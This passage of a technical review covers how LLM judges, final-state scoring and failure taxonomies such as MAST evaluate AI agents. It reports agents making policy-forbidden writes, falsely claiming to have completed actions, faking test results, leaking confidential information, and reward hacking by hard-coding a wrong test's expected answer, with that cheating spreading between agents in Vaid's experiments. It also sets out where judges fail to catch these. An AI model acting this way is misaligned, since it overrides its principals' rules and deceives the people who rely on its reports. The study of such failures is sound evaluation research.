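Comparing panels with the best judge is somewhat unfair to panels, because nobody knows which judge is best until they have labels. On the first task, the worst judge scored 64.4%, so the panel protected against a bad choice. Kohli similarly explains that Verga and colleagues got an earlier, more favourable result because they compared panels with the average judge. None of the four tasks involved an agent, but the panel's weak result in AgentJudgeBench fits the same pattern.

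A panel may be more useful for deciding which cases people should check. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how agents handle risk, all five judges agreed on 86 of 243 cases, and 97.7% of those verdicts were correct. On the 140 cases decided by a majority, the best single judge was right only 60.7% of the time. Kohli found a higher error rate among unanimous verdicts, 9.1% on the first task, so a developer should still check a sample of them. Accepting only unanimous verdicts, as in AURA-Eval, leaves almost two thirds of the cases for people to decide.

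## How judges score whole episodes against the final state and human labels

In a full episode, the agent's calls take effect, unlike the plans in AgentJudgeBench, which never ran. An evaluator can therefore compare the final database with what it should contain, as the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench does. Im tested whether an LLM judge reaches the same verdicts on 50 of τ²-bench's airline tasks and 40 of its retail tasks. Agents running GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini attempted each task 24 times in total, which gave 2,160 episodes. GPT-4.1 mini also played the customer.

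### The cancelled reservation

In one episode, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation, which the airline's policy prohibits. The agent calls `cancel_reservation` anyway, the database records the cancellation, and the conversation ends politely.

The tool did not stop the agent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that an airline's cancellation tool may check only that the reservation exists, while a retail tool that also checks the order's status returns an error and changes nothing. This may be one reason forbidden writes were much more common in the airline tasks. Without added safeguards, they occurred in 58 of 300 airline episodes and 2 of 240 retail episodes. Another likely reason, according to Im, is that few of the retail tasks require a refusal.

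Final-state scoring fails the episode because the reservation should still be active, but the LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passes it. The judge's prompt contains the conversation, the tool calls and the simulated customer's instructions, but neither the reference nor the policy. The prompt therefore shows that the customer wanted a cancellation and that the agent made it, but not that the airline forbids it. A second version of the judge also receives the policy.

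The fourth evaluator is a rule-based check that depends only on whether the task calls for a change to the data and whether the agent made one.

| | Agent changed data | Agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Task calls for a change** | Correct action | Missed action |
| **Task calls for no change** | Forbidden write | Correct refusal |

The cancelled reservation belongs in the bottom-left cell, which Im calls a premature commitment. The check ignores what the agent changed, so a refund of the wrong amount would count as a correct action.

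Im suggests that a company without full references could still use this check by specifying, for each type of request, whether the data should change. That would not have worked here because whether a cancellation is allowed depends on the fare and the booking date, so someone would have to decide each case.

### Repeatability and validity

The judge assessed every episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Its verdict matched final-state scoring on only 56.2% of episodes.

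| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Final-state scoring passed** | 1,136 | 17 |
| **Final-state scoring failed** | 929 | 78 |

Im's judge passed 96% of the episodes, including 929 of the 1,007 that final-state scoring failed. A judge that passed every episode would have matched final-state scoring 53.4% of the time and given the same verdicts on every rerun. The counts in the table give a kappa of only about 0.07 between Im's judge and final-state scoring.

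Repeatability means a judge gives the same verdict on the same thing each time, and validity means the verdict measures what it should. A bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilograms is repeatable but not valid. Taking a vote over several runs of a judge can remove random variation, but it cannot correct a steady tendency to pass episodes. Im cites the study by Norman, Rivera and Hughes as another case in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time and were still biased.

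The table does not show which evaluator was right, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand, without seeing the reference or any evaluator's verdict. For each episode, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing data.

On the first question, final-state scoring matched the human labels 81.8% of the time, the rule-based check 76.6% and the judge 58.4%, after weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 episodes. Marking every request as correctly handled would have matched the labels 56.8% of the time. Nearly all the judge's errors were false passes, and it passed about 92% of the episodes that the human labelers failed.

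Final-state scoring was not always right either. In 11.2% of all episodes, it gave a failing score even though the human labelers thought the agent had handled the request correctly. Faults in the benchmark's references may explain some of these cases.

### Eleven forbidden writes

The judge passed all 11 forbidden writes in the labelled sample, with or without the policy. Im had cut each tool result to 600 characters and each transcript to 12,000. With complete transcripts, the judge still passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it, so the cuts do not explain most of these errors. Im then gave the complete transcripts to two stronger models.

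| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Wrong decisions about changing data caught, of 53 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 | Catch rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 | 10 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 | 13 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 19 points |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 | 13 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 | 44 points |
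| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 | 23 points |
| Rule-based check | 0 | 24 | 2 | 42 points |
| Final-state scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 | 59 points |

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the people had found correct in every respect. Mohammadi recommends subtracting a judge's flag rate on clean runs from its flag rate on faulty versions of the same runs. The last column only approximates this measure, because the good and bad episodes here are not paired. By that approximation, the policy made GPT-5.6 Sol much worse and hardly changed the other two judges.

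The rule-based check caught all 11 forbidden writes, but this is no evidence in its favour, because every forbidden write fails the check by definition. Im counted an episode as a forbidden write if the human labellers rejected the agent's decision and the agent had made a change that the reference did not call for. The check's result on all 53 wrong decisions is more informative. It missed 29 of them, and in 25 of those the agent was supposed to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

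Eleven cases are also very few. If they were independent, passing 6 of 11 would be compatible with a true rate between 23% and 83%. All three judge models came from OpenAI, and the one that judged all 2,160 episodes was a small model from 2025. Other judges may do better, but the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, suggests that they may still miss many forbidden writes or reject a lot of good work.

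### Do people agree on policy compliance?

The two people who labelled the episodes often disagreed about whether an agent had followed the policy. They agreed on 65% of episodes at first, with a kappa of 0.317. They then met once to settle the criterion and separately answered this question again. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly to 0.306 because both now called more episodes compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.686 on whether the agent had handled the request correctly.

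One of the two was Im, and the other worked at the same company. People with less in common might have agreed even less. They settled the remaining disagreements in a meeting, where they decided 80 of the 360 final labels across the three questions.

Labeling every episode compliant matched the final policy labels 68.8% of the time, and no evaluator did better. The four main evaluators scored between 59.5% and 67.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, when given the policy, scored 46.0%. These figures are weak evidence that judges cannot assess compliance, since even a good judge would score poorly against unreliable labels.

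The new criterion also covered only the final state. An episode counted as compliant if that state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made a mistake along the way and corrected it. An episode in which the agent skipped a required check but reached a compliant final state by luck would probably count too.

### Skipped checks behind a correct final state

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents get lucky in this way. Suppose an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a customer says they booked this morning. If the agent cancels without looking up the date and the customer was telling the truth, the database ends up correct, but skipping the check could also let a customer who lies cancel after the deadline.

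Rabinovich and colleagues build on ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into code that checks each data-changing call. For the 24-hour rule, this code looks up the reservation and reads its date. They rerun the code for every change the agent made and note what information it looks up. They then search the earlier trace for a tool call that gave the agent the same information, possibly through a different tool. If they find none, they count a near miss.

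Six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each attempted 50 airline tasks four times on a corrected version of τ²-bench. Near misses occurred in 8 to 17% of runs that changed data, even though the final state was correct. Im quotes this range as a share of calls, but it is a share of runs. Near misses are not forbidden writes, because the policy allowed the change, but the agent made it without checking whether it was allowed.

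The rate depends heavily on what counts as a required check. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted individual calls in successful runs and found that 25.4% of data-changing calls in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks lacked at least one required lookup. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues that used a broader definition, which includes made-up communications, and found violations in 27 to 78% of reported successes on the original τ-bench.

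The search for earlier lookups can also go wrong. Results from the search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched human labels perfectly on about 400 runs. GPT-5.1 Codex's code often failed to find lookups that the agent had made, so it reported many near misses that had not happened.

### False reports of success

Final-state scoring passes near misses, but it catches agents that report success when the database shows failure. Advani examined 9,876 τ²-bench traces from eight models. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with the agent claiming to have completed the action. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3 Max Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

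Such claims made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks. The simulated customer can also check the state in telecom tasks, which may discourage false claims. But telecom is the only domain where this is the case, so other differences could explain the gap.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five judges, did no better at spotting these runs when it received the full task specification. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, compared with 0.64 for the judge, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

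Advani estimates that if people reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes and the judge 13%. Half of the classifier's flags would be correct, compared with 58% of the judge's. But these figures imply that false successes made up nearly half of the judge's test set and only about 7% of the classifier's. If the judge were tested on runs with that 7% share and its error rates stayed the same, only about one in nine of its flags would be correct.

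The classifier has weaknesses too. Its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Advani also labeled the false successes using patterns in the closing messages. Human review confirmed 91.5% of the labels in a sample of failed runs.

### Web and phone agents

The rules that decide whether a web agent succeeded can be too strict. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 web-agent runs from five benchmarks. The experts considered 83.8% of the runs that passed the benchmarks' official rules successful, but the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs the experts considered successful. One reason is that a rule may allow only one listing on a shopping site when another would do just as well.

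The LLM judges had the opposite weakness and passed runs that had failed. The most precise of the 12 judges tested, which used GPT-4o, correctly passed 83.1% of the successful runs, but three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. A developer who used its verdicts to select training examples would train the next agent partly on failed runs.

These judges are now old. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on runs by phone agents, and the best judge for each of five benchmarks was right 88 to 95% of the time. This accuracy includes runs correctly marked as failures as well as those correctly marked as successes, so it is not directly comparable with the 70% precision on web tasks. A developer with a new task has to choose a judge before having any labels for it. When the researchers chose the judge that did best on the other benchmarks, accuracy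 was up to 4.5 points lower than with the best judge for that benchmark.

Some of the errors on phones came from changes that no screenshot showed, such as a setting the agent had switched on in the background. Others came from judges that looked mainly at the last screenshot and missed earlier evidence of success.

### Letting the judge decide only some runs

A judge that is unreliable overall may still be reliable on the runs it is most certain about. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, let a judge decide only those runs and leave the rest to people. The procedure has four steps:

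1. The judge gives each run a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to have succeeded.
2. On runs with known outcomes, the software tries 40 cut-off scores. For each one, it computes the error rate, which is the share of runs at or below the cut-off that had in fact succeeded.
3. It accepts a cut-off only if the evidence is strong enough that the true error rate is at most 10%.
4. It uses the accepted cut-off that covers the most runs. The judge rejects new runs at or below it, and people read the others.

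Existing methods carry out the third step as if every run were separate evidence. *SCOPE* (2026), for example, provides such a guarantee for judges that compare two replies, but it assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. Agent benchmarks often break this assumption because many agents attempt the same task. If a booking is very hard, ten attempts at it will probably all fail, and the tenth failure adds little evidence about how the judge would do on other bookings.

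A standard formula estimates how much independent evidence the runs contain:

effective runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the typical number of attempts per task, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of attempts at the same task. One of Gan and colleagues' datasets has 520 runs of agents working in a computer terminal but covers only 13 tasks. With 40 attempts per task and a correlation of 0.43, the 520 runs provide about as much statistical information as 30 independent runs.

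Ignoring this can make a judge look safer than it is. On a set of simple web tasks with a correlation of 0.80, the usual method let one judge decide 98% of the runs at an error limit of 20%. When Gan and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of tasks from the same data, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the samples, although the method was supposed to keep this to at most 5% of them.

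Their alternative resamples in the same way before it accepts a cut-off. It draws many random samples of tasks, allowing repeats and keeping all the attempts at each task together. It accepts a cut-off only if the error rate stays within the limit in all but about 1 in 800 of these samples. The guarantee is approximate and isn't proven for small samples, but in simulations it failed at most 1% of the time with as few as 20 tasks. The usual method's guarantee also held in those simulations, so the evidence that the usual method fails in practice comes from a single dataset.

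The main judge is a small model with 4 billion parameters that Gan and colleagues trained on labelled runs. At an error limit of 10%, its coverage was 0.297 on τ²-bench and 0.585 on the runs from AgentRewardBench. Out of 1,000 τ²-bench runs, the judge would reject 297 without anyone reading them and leave 703 for people to read. Up to about 30 of the rejected runs could be successes. At six minutes per run, the judge would save about 30 of the 100 hours of reading.

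The saving on τ²-bench may be smaller in practice. The published coverage figures appear to come from choosing the cut-off on the test runs, since they mostly match another set of results produced that way. On the separate τ²-bench runs meant for choosing cut-offs, the same judge's coverage was only 0.150. On the corresponding web runs it was 0.537, much closer to the published figure.

Larger models did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had a coverage of 0.704 on the web runs but 0 on τ²-bench, where no cut-off met the error limit. Calibrating its scores cannot help, because the method uses only the judge's ranking of the runs.

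The procedure also covers only rejections. In principle, the judge could pass runs that score above a second cut-off, but at an error limit of 10% the method could not certify passes on any of the seven datasets. A developer can therefore save time on obvious failures, but people still have to read every run before it counts as a success, including runs that contain a forbidden write but get a high score from the judge.

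### When false alarms dominate

Judges can also mark far too many good outputs as failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools. The company's LLM judges assess chat replies, not agent traces, and each looks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or a reply that is too advanced for the student. Over six months, the judges ran 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures, but a second model did not confirm 94% of those flags.

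The team then tested 21 of these judges on 2,482 synthetic cases. The judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were real failures. The team responded by choosing a suitable model for each judge and rewriting many of the instructions to reserve a fail for clear and serious problems. It also reran many of the judges up to five times and flagged a reply only if every run failed it. After these changes, the judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real, so precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

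The difference from Im's study has a lot to do with how common failures are. Final-state scoring failed 47% of Im's episodes, so a judge that passes nearly everything makes many false passes. MagicSchool's 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts on the synthetic cases, and only a few dozen of those cases involved real failures. Wrongly flagging just 1% of replies would have produced about 520 false alarms.

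The team also wrote 570 severe failures to check that the judges were not simply becoming too lenient, and the new versions caught all of them. But these failures were deliberately unambiguous, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judges catch subtler ones. The precision figures may also be too high, because the team used the same 2,482 cases to choose the final versions.

Copying these changes would be a mistake for a judge like Im's, which already gives the same verdict nearly every time. Requiring several fails before flagging an episode could only make it pass more episodes. Rohlfs and colleagues accept that risk because their flags go to analysts who decide what to improve, while separate systems protect students in real time.

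Five other judges, meant to check whether a reply followed all of its instructions, never became good enough to deploy. Their task was much like checking an agent against a policy. The best version of the tool-instruction judge still flagged 17% of the synthetic cases. Rohlfs and colleagues think a fixed set of criteria cannot cover long instructions that change with every conversation, and they now favour a separate judge for each of the most important instructions.

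Im similarly proposes turning each policy clause into a check on specific events in the trace, and handling clauses that are open to interpretation separately. The 24-hour cancellation rule would be easy to check this way.

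## The MAST taxonomy of multi-agent failures

A developer who knows only that a run failed has little idea what to fix. Suppose a team of agents writes a chess program that accepts illegal moves. The programmer agent may have ignored the request, the tester may have checked too little, or one agent may have noticed the problem and not told the others. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, names and defines 14 failure modes like these. Much of the later work on multi-agent failures starts from MAST, although MAST only classifies failures and does not locate the step that caused them.

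### How the researchers built it

Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of starting with a list. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems and noted what went wrong, comparing and merging their notes until they found no new kinds of failure in new traces. This took more than 120 hours in total.

The researchers then tested whether people could apply the categories consistently. In three rounds covering 15 traces, experts labelled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, far above the 0.31 that Im and a colleague reached on policy compliance. But the experts had worked out the definitions together, so people who had only read the definitions would probably agree less.

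Finally, the researchers gave the definitions to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and used it as a judge to label traces. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised its kappa with the human experts from 0.58 to 0.77. The researchers then used this judge to label 1,642 traces from seven systems. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester, while HyperAgent fixes bugs in existing code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one simulated app, such as Spotify. AG2 is a general framework that the researchers used for mathematics and other tasks. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose assistants. The systems ran mostly on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and older models.

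### The 14 failure modes

The first digit of each number in the table gives the category. Category 1 is system design, category 2 is misalignment between agents, and category 3 is task verification.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a constraint or requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its role, for example by doing another agent's job | 1.5% |
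| 1.3 Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats completed steps | 15.7% |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and goes back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise when they should stop | 12.4% |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information without asking | 6.8% |
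| 2.3 Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent has information that others need and does not share it | 0.85% |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent contributed | 1.9% |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not fit its reasoning | 13.2% |
| 3.1 Premature termination | A run ends before the agents have met the goal or exchanged what they need | 6.2% |
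| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | The agents skip all or part of the checking | 8.2% |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | The agents check something but do it badly | 9.1% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are shares of all labelled failures, not of runs. One run can have several labels, and AG2 runs on three benchmarks averaged between 2.2 and 3.1. At three labels per run, a failure mode with a 15.7% share could occur in nearly half of the runs.

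System design accounts for 44% of the labels, misalignment for 32% and verification for 24%. Most of the failure modes could also occur in a single agent. Only information withholding and ignoring another agent's input require a second agent by definition, and together they make up less than 3% of the labels. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora et al., 2026) used MAST to describe the failures of single agents that diagnose faults in computer systems.

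### Failures in the traces

HyperAgent produced a good example of a reasoning-action mismatch while fixing a bug in pylint, a Python code checker. An unrecognised option made pylint print a long technical error instead of a readable message. HyperAgent's Navigator, the agent that searches the code, identified the cause and drafted a fix. But its message to the Planner, which directs the work, contained only the relevant files and functions. The Planner then set out to investigate how to change the error handling, which the Navigator had already worked out.

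In the example of information withholding, the Navigator thought of a possible fix for a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib but sent the Planner only some code. Later in the run, the Executor, which was supposed to run the tests, wrote that its output was "just an example", but the Planner thanked it for running them.

Cemri and colleagues illustrate incorrect verification with a chess program written by MetaGPT. The tests checked that pieces such as the knight and bishop could make certain moves, but not that the program rejected illegal ones. A tester can run many such checks without finding out whether the program enforces the rules of chess.

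Other failure modes are easier to recognise. In AppWorld, a Spotify agent asked its supervisor for an access token, a temporary code that lets a program use an account. The supervisor looked up the account passwords, and the agents used a password as the token without asking for clarification. In an AG2 run, one agent correctly explained that a maths problem about ribbon lacked the information needed to solve it. The other agent did not recognise that the task was over, so it kept telling the first to continue.

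### Similar symptoms, different labels

The pylint and Matplotlib examples show that the boundaries between modes are unclear. In both, the Navigator worked out a fix and did not pass it on, but one is labeled as a mismatch and the other as withholding. In a third HyperAgent example, the Navigator also kept a fix to itself, but the labels are step repetition, conversation reset and disobeying a role. The true share of withholding may therefore be higher than the reported 0.85%, because the annotator may have labeled many such cases as mismatch, which has a 13.2% share.

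The invented shop's refund without a photo is just as hard to classify. It could be a failure to ask for clarification, because neither agent asked for the photo. It could also be incomplete verification, because nobody checked the claim, or disobeying the task specification, if the agents' instructions mentioned the photo rule. Two developers could therefore count the same problem in different categories.

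Cemri and colleagues point out that missing information can result from an agent withholding it, another agent ignoring it, or the system losing part of the conversation. They give this as a reason for fine-grained failure modes, but also warn that an automated annotator may confuse modes with similar symptoms. Correlations between pairs of modes reach 0.63, which could mean that the failures occur together or that the annotator mixes them up.

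A correct label can also fail to identify the cause of a failure. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a monitoring framework, links task derailment to both hallucination and instructions injected by an attacker. A developer would respond to a hallucination with better checks and to an attack with better security, so the label alone does little to help them choose a fix.

MAST lacks a specific mode for some failures. In one HyperAgent run, the editor agent reported that it had changed a file when it had not, and the next test failed. Cemri and colleagues classify this as premature termination. The false report seems more important than the run stopping short of its goal, but a developer who saw only the count of premature terminations would not know about it.

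Formatting errors would probably count as disobeying the task specification in MAST, although the agents may have understood the task. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, running on Qwen2.5 14B. Formatting errors caused 53% of its failures on one set of questions and 57% on another. They should be rarer with newer models and with tools that enforce a schema.

### What the shares depend on

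The experts read only 150 traces, fewer than one in ten, so nearly all the evidence about each failure mode's share comes from the o1 annotator. A kappa of 0.77 shows good agreement on average, but a single figure for all modes can hide poor agreement on rare ones.

The shares also depend on which systems and tasks the researchers chose. On the same programming tasks with the same model, MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories but 1.56 times as many in verification. This fits ChatDev's design, which has separate phases for reviewing and testing. A dataset with more MetaGPT runs would have made verification look like a bigger problem for multi-agent systems.

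Failures also vary with the task, although the paper is inconsistent about how. The text reports far fewer misalignment failures on simple maths problems than on two other benchmarks, but the table shows more, at 1.33 per run compared with 1.01 and 1.21.

Version 2 of the paper, based on about 200 traces, gave the categories shares of 42%, 37% and 21%. These differ from the version 3 shares by at most five percentage points, but the older figures are still quoted. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses them eight months after version 3 came out.

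The annotator also found failure modes in successful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, so a label does not mean that the run failed. A successful run can plausibly include wasteful or risky behaviour, such as repeated steps or weak tests. But the annotator also labelled a third of the successful MetaGPT runs as disobeying the task specification, compared with a sixth of the failed ones, which is harder to explain. Either the benchmark's test of success ignored some requirements or the annotator was too strict.

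Cemri and colleagues conclude from this comparison that some modes are more "fatal" than others. They name being unaware of termination conditions and information withholding, which appeared only in failed runs. But the percentages fit a sample of only 22 successful and 38 failed runs, with four cases of the first mode and two of the second. If the labels were unrelated to success, all four cases of the first mode would still fall among the failed runs about 15% of the time, and both cases of the second about 40% of the time.

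### Other ways to divide failures

MAST describes teams that work for one user or organisation towards a shared goal. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that work for different people or companies, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent had private documents and ran in its own container, so it could learn what the others knew only by asking. From more than 2,500 runs on models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, the researchers derived a taxonomy called A²-Failures. It has 20 modes in four categories:

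- discovering other agents and delegating work to them
- keeping records consistent with the facts and with each other
- verifying what other agents claim
- acting in the interest of the person or company the agent represents, within the rules

In one legal task, an agent wrote that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. Another agent listed in its directory had the report, but the first agent never contacted that agent. Shekkizhar and colleagues call this a "confident false missing". They found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation.

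The biggest difference from MAST is that the same behaviour can be right for one agent and wrong for another. MAST always treats withholding important information as a failure, but a buyer's agent should conceal its maximum price from the seller. In one negotiation over a service outage, the two agents agreed on a $24,000 credit and passed all ten checks on the outcome. However, the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about who was responsible for the outage, a failure for which MAST has no mode, and scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct.

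Analysis agents did much of the tagging in A²-Failures and may have missed failures. The researchers also ran each company's models mainly in a scaffold suited to them, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. They therefore make claims about which failures occur, but not about how often.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, classify failures by how they arise in a group. Their report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, covers agents under the control of a single organisation, as MAST does. It has six failure modes:

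- one agent's errors spreading through the system
- poor communication
- agents built on similar models failing on the same inputs
- agents reinforcing each other's mistakes
- agents misjudging what others know or want
- agents pursuing their own objectives at the expense of the group

MAST covers communication well, but has no failure modes for shared weaknesses, conformity or conflicting incentives. These are properties of the group, so an annotator who labels one agent's mistake at a time can easily overlook them. The report is a guide to risks and does not count failures in traces, so it is useful for deciding what to test but not for estimating how common each failure is.

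Other taxonomies divide failures more narrowly. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes Greyling's taxonomy, which sorts failures by the part of the scaffold an engineer would need to repair. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentAsk, which covers only handoffs and divides their errors into data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps.

| Taxonomy | What it divides | What it covers that MAST has no mode for |
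|---|---|---|
| A²-Failures | Interactions between agents that serve different interests | Leaks, collusion, false claims of completed work, use of expired approvals |
| Reid and colleagues | Mechanisms by which a group fails | Conformity, shared weaknesses, conflicting incentives |
| Greyling | Parts of the scaffold | The place where an engineer should make the repair |
| AgentAsk | Errors in handoffs | Separate types of faulty message |

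Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that existing work has not produced a unified taxonomy that includes tools, memory, communication, security and the spread of faults. A complete taxonomy might be too long to use. A shop whose agents all work for it could start with MAST and add failure modes for false reports and forbidden writes.

### A case with no clear mode

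In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tried to apply MAST to a newer model. They had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with the agents organised in five ways. In one, the agents forecast independently and the system combined their answers. In others, they criticised each other's forecasts, worked in sequence or discussed the question until they agreed.

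Nechepurenko and Shuvalov examined the three events on which the arrangements disagreed most. The first was whether oil would reach a certain price, which it did. The agents that criticised each other gave this a probability of 12%, while three other arrangements gave between 55% and 85%. The researchers classify this as a communication breakdown in MAST's second category.

The second was a bet on an American football game. In most of the arrangements, the agents answered 50% because they had no useful information, but the agents working in sequence settled on 25%. The researchers put this in the third category because the later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had any evidence.

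The third event was an acting nomination for Renate Reinsve, which she received. Four arrangements gave it a probability of at least 83%, but the agents that had to reach agreement ended up at 35%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov could not find a mode that fitted well. They considered mode 2.4 the closest and describe it as "state desynchronization". But mode 2.4 in MAST is information withholding, and nothing in their account suggests that any agent withheld information. The agents seem to have influenced one another too much, which is close to what Reid and colleagues call conformity bias.

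These are three extreme cases out of 100, and assigning a low probability to an event that happens is not necessarily a mistake. They still suggest a gap in MAST, which has a failure mode for agents that ignore other agents but none for agents that follow them too readily.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Following other agents too readily can have much more serious consequences than a bad forecast. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most running GPT-5.6 Luna, to test whether agents copy reward hacking from their teammates. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how an evaluator grades the work.

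Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail that test. Agents had instructions not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

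In team experiments, the agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. The system labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions.

| What GPT-5.6 Luna agents had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| A record with no accepted cheats | 44% |
| A record with one accepted cheat | 96% |
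| An accepted cheat with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from four experiments, so only the second and third are directly comparable. The 44% is high partly because the instructions for teams included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and some agents apparently took this description of the test as permission to cheat. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without it.

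Vaid also reports a larger gap, with 94% of agents cheating after seeing an accepted cheat and 4% after seeing only honest work. In that experiment, however, the agents' real teammates produced the record. Problems that led one agent to cheat probably led the next one to cheat too, so the problems may explain part of the gap. The experiments in which Vaid planted a cheat in the record are better evidence that seeing a cheat caused agents to cheat.

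Cheats still influenced other agents after being rejected. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. The next agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Vaid recommends using hidden tests before the system accepts any work, and suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

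Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents did not post warnings, 11% of the agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating can spread widely, but whether it does depends a lot on the task.

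An evaluator using MAST would label each agent's cheating as disobeying the task specification, and might label the faulty test as incorrect verification. Counts of these labels would not show that one agent's cheating had led others to cheat. To find that out, the evaluator would need to record what each agent had seen before it cheated and test agents in teams as well as alone.

### Better design or better models?

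Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not eliminate all the failures in MAST. They argue that even skilled people fail in a badly designed organisation, and support their conjecture with two changes to ChatDev that kept GPT-4o as the model.

The first change gave each agent a clearer role, allowed only senior agents to end a discussion, and told the tester to look for unusual cases. The second let the agents repeat their work until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that they had dealt with all the reviews. On 32 programming tasks, the success rate was 25.0% originally, 34.4% with the first change, and 40.6% with the second.

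These gains amount to three and five more tasks. Even if no task got worse, five changes in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The repeated reviews also gave the agents more attempts, so the improvement may come partly from extra work rather than better organisation. On HumanEval, an easier programming benchmark, success rose from 89.6% to only 90.3% and 91.5%.

Tests of AG2 on maths problems are more reliable because the researchers repeated each one six times. A better prompt raised accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work among three specialised agents raised it by about the same amount with GPT-4o but made no clear difference with GPT-4.

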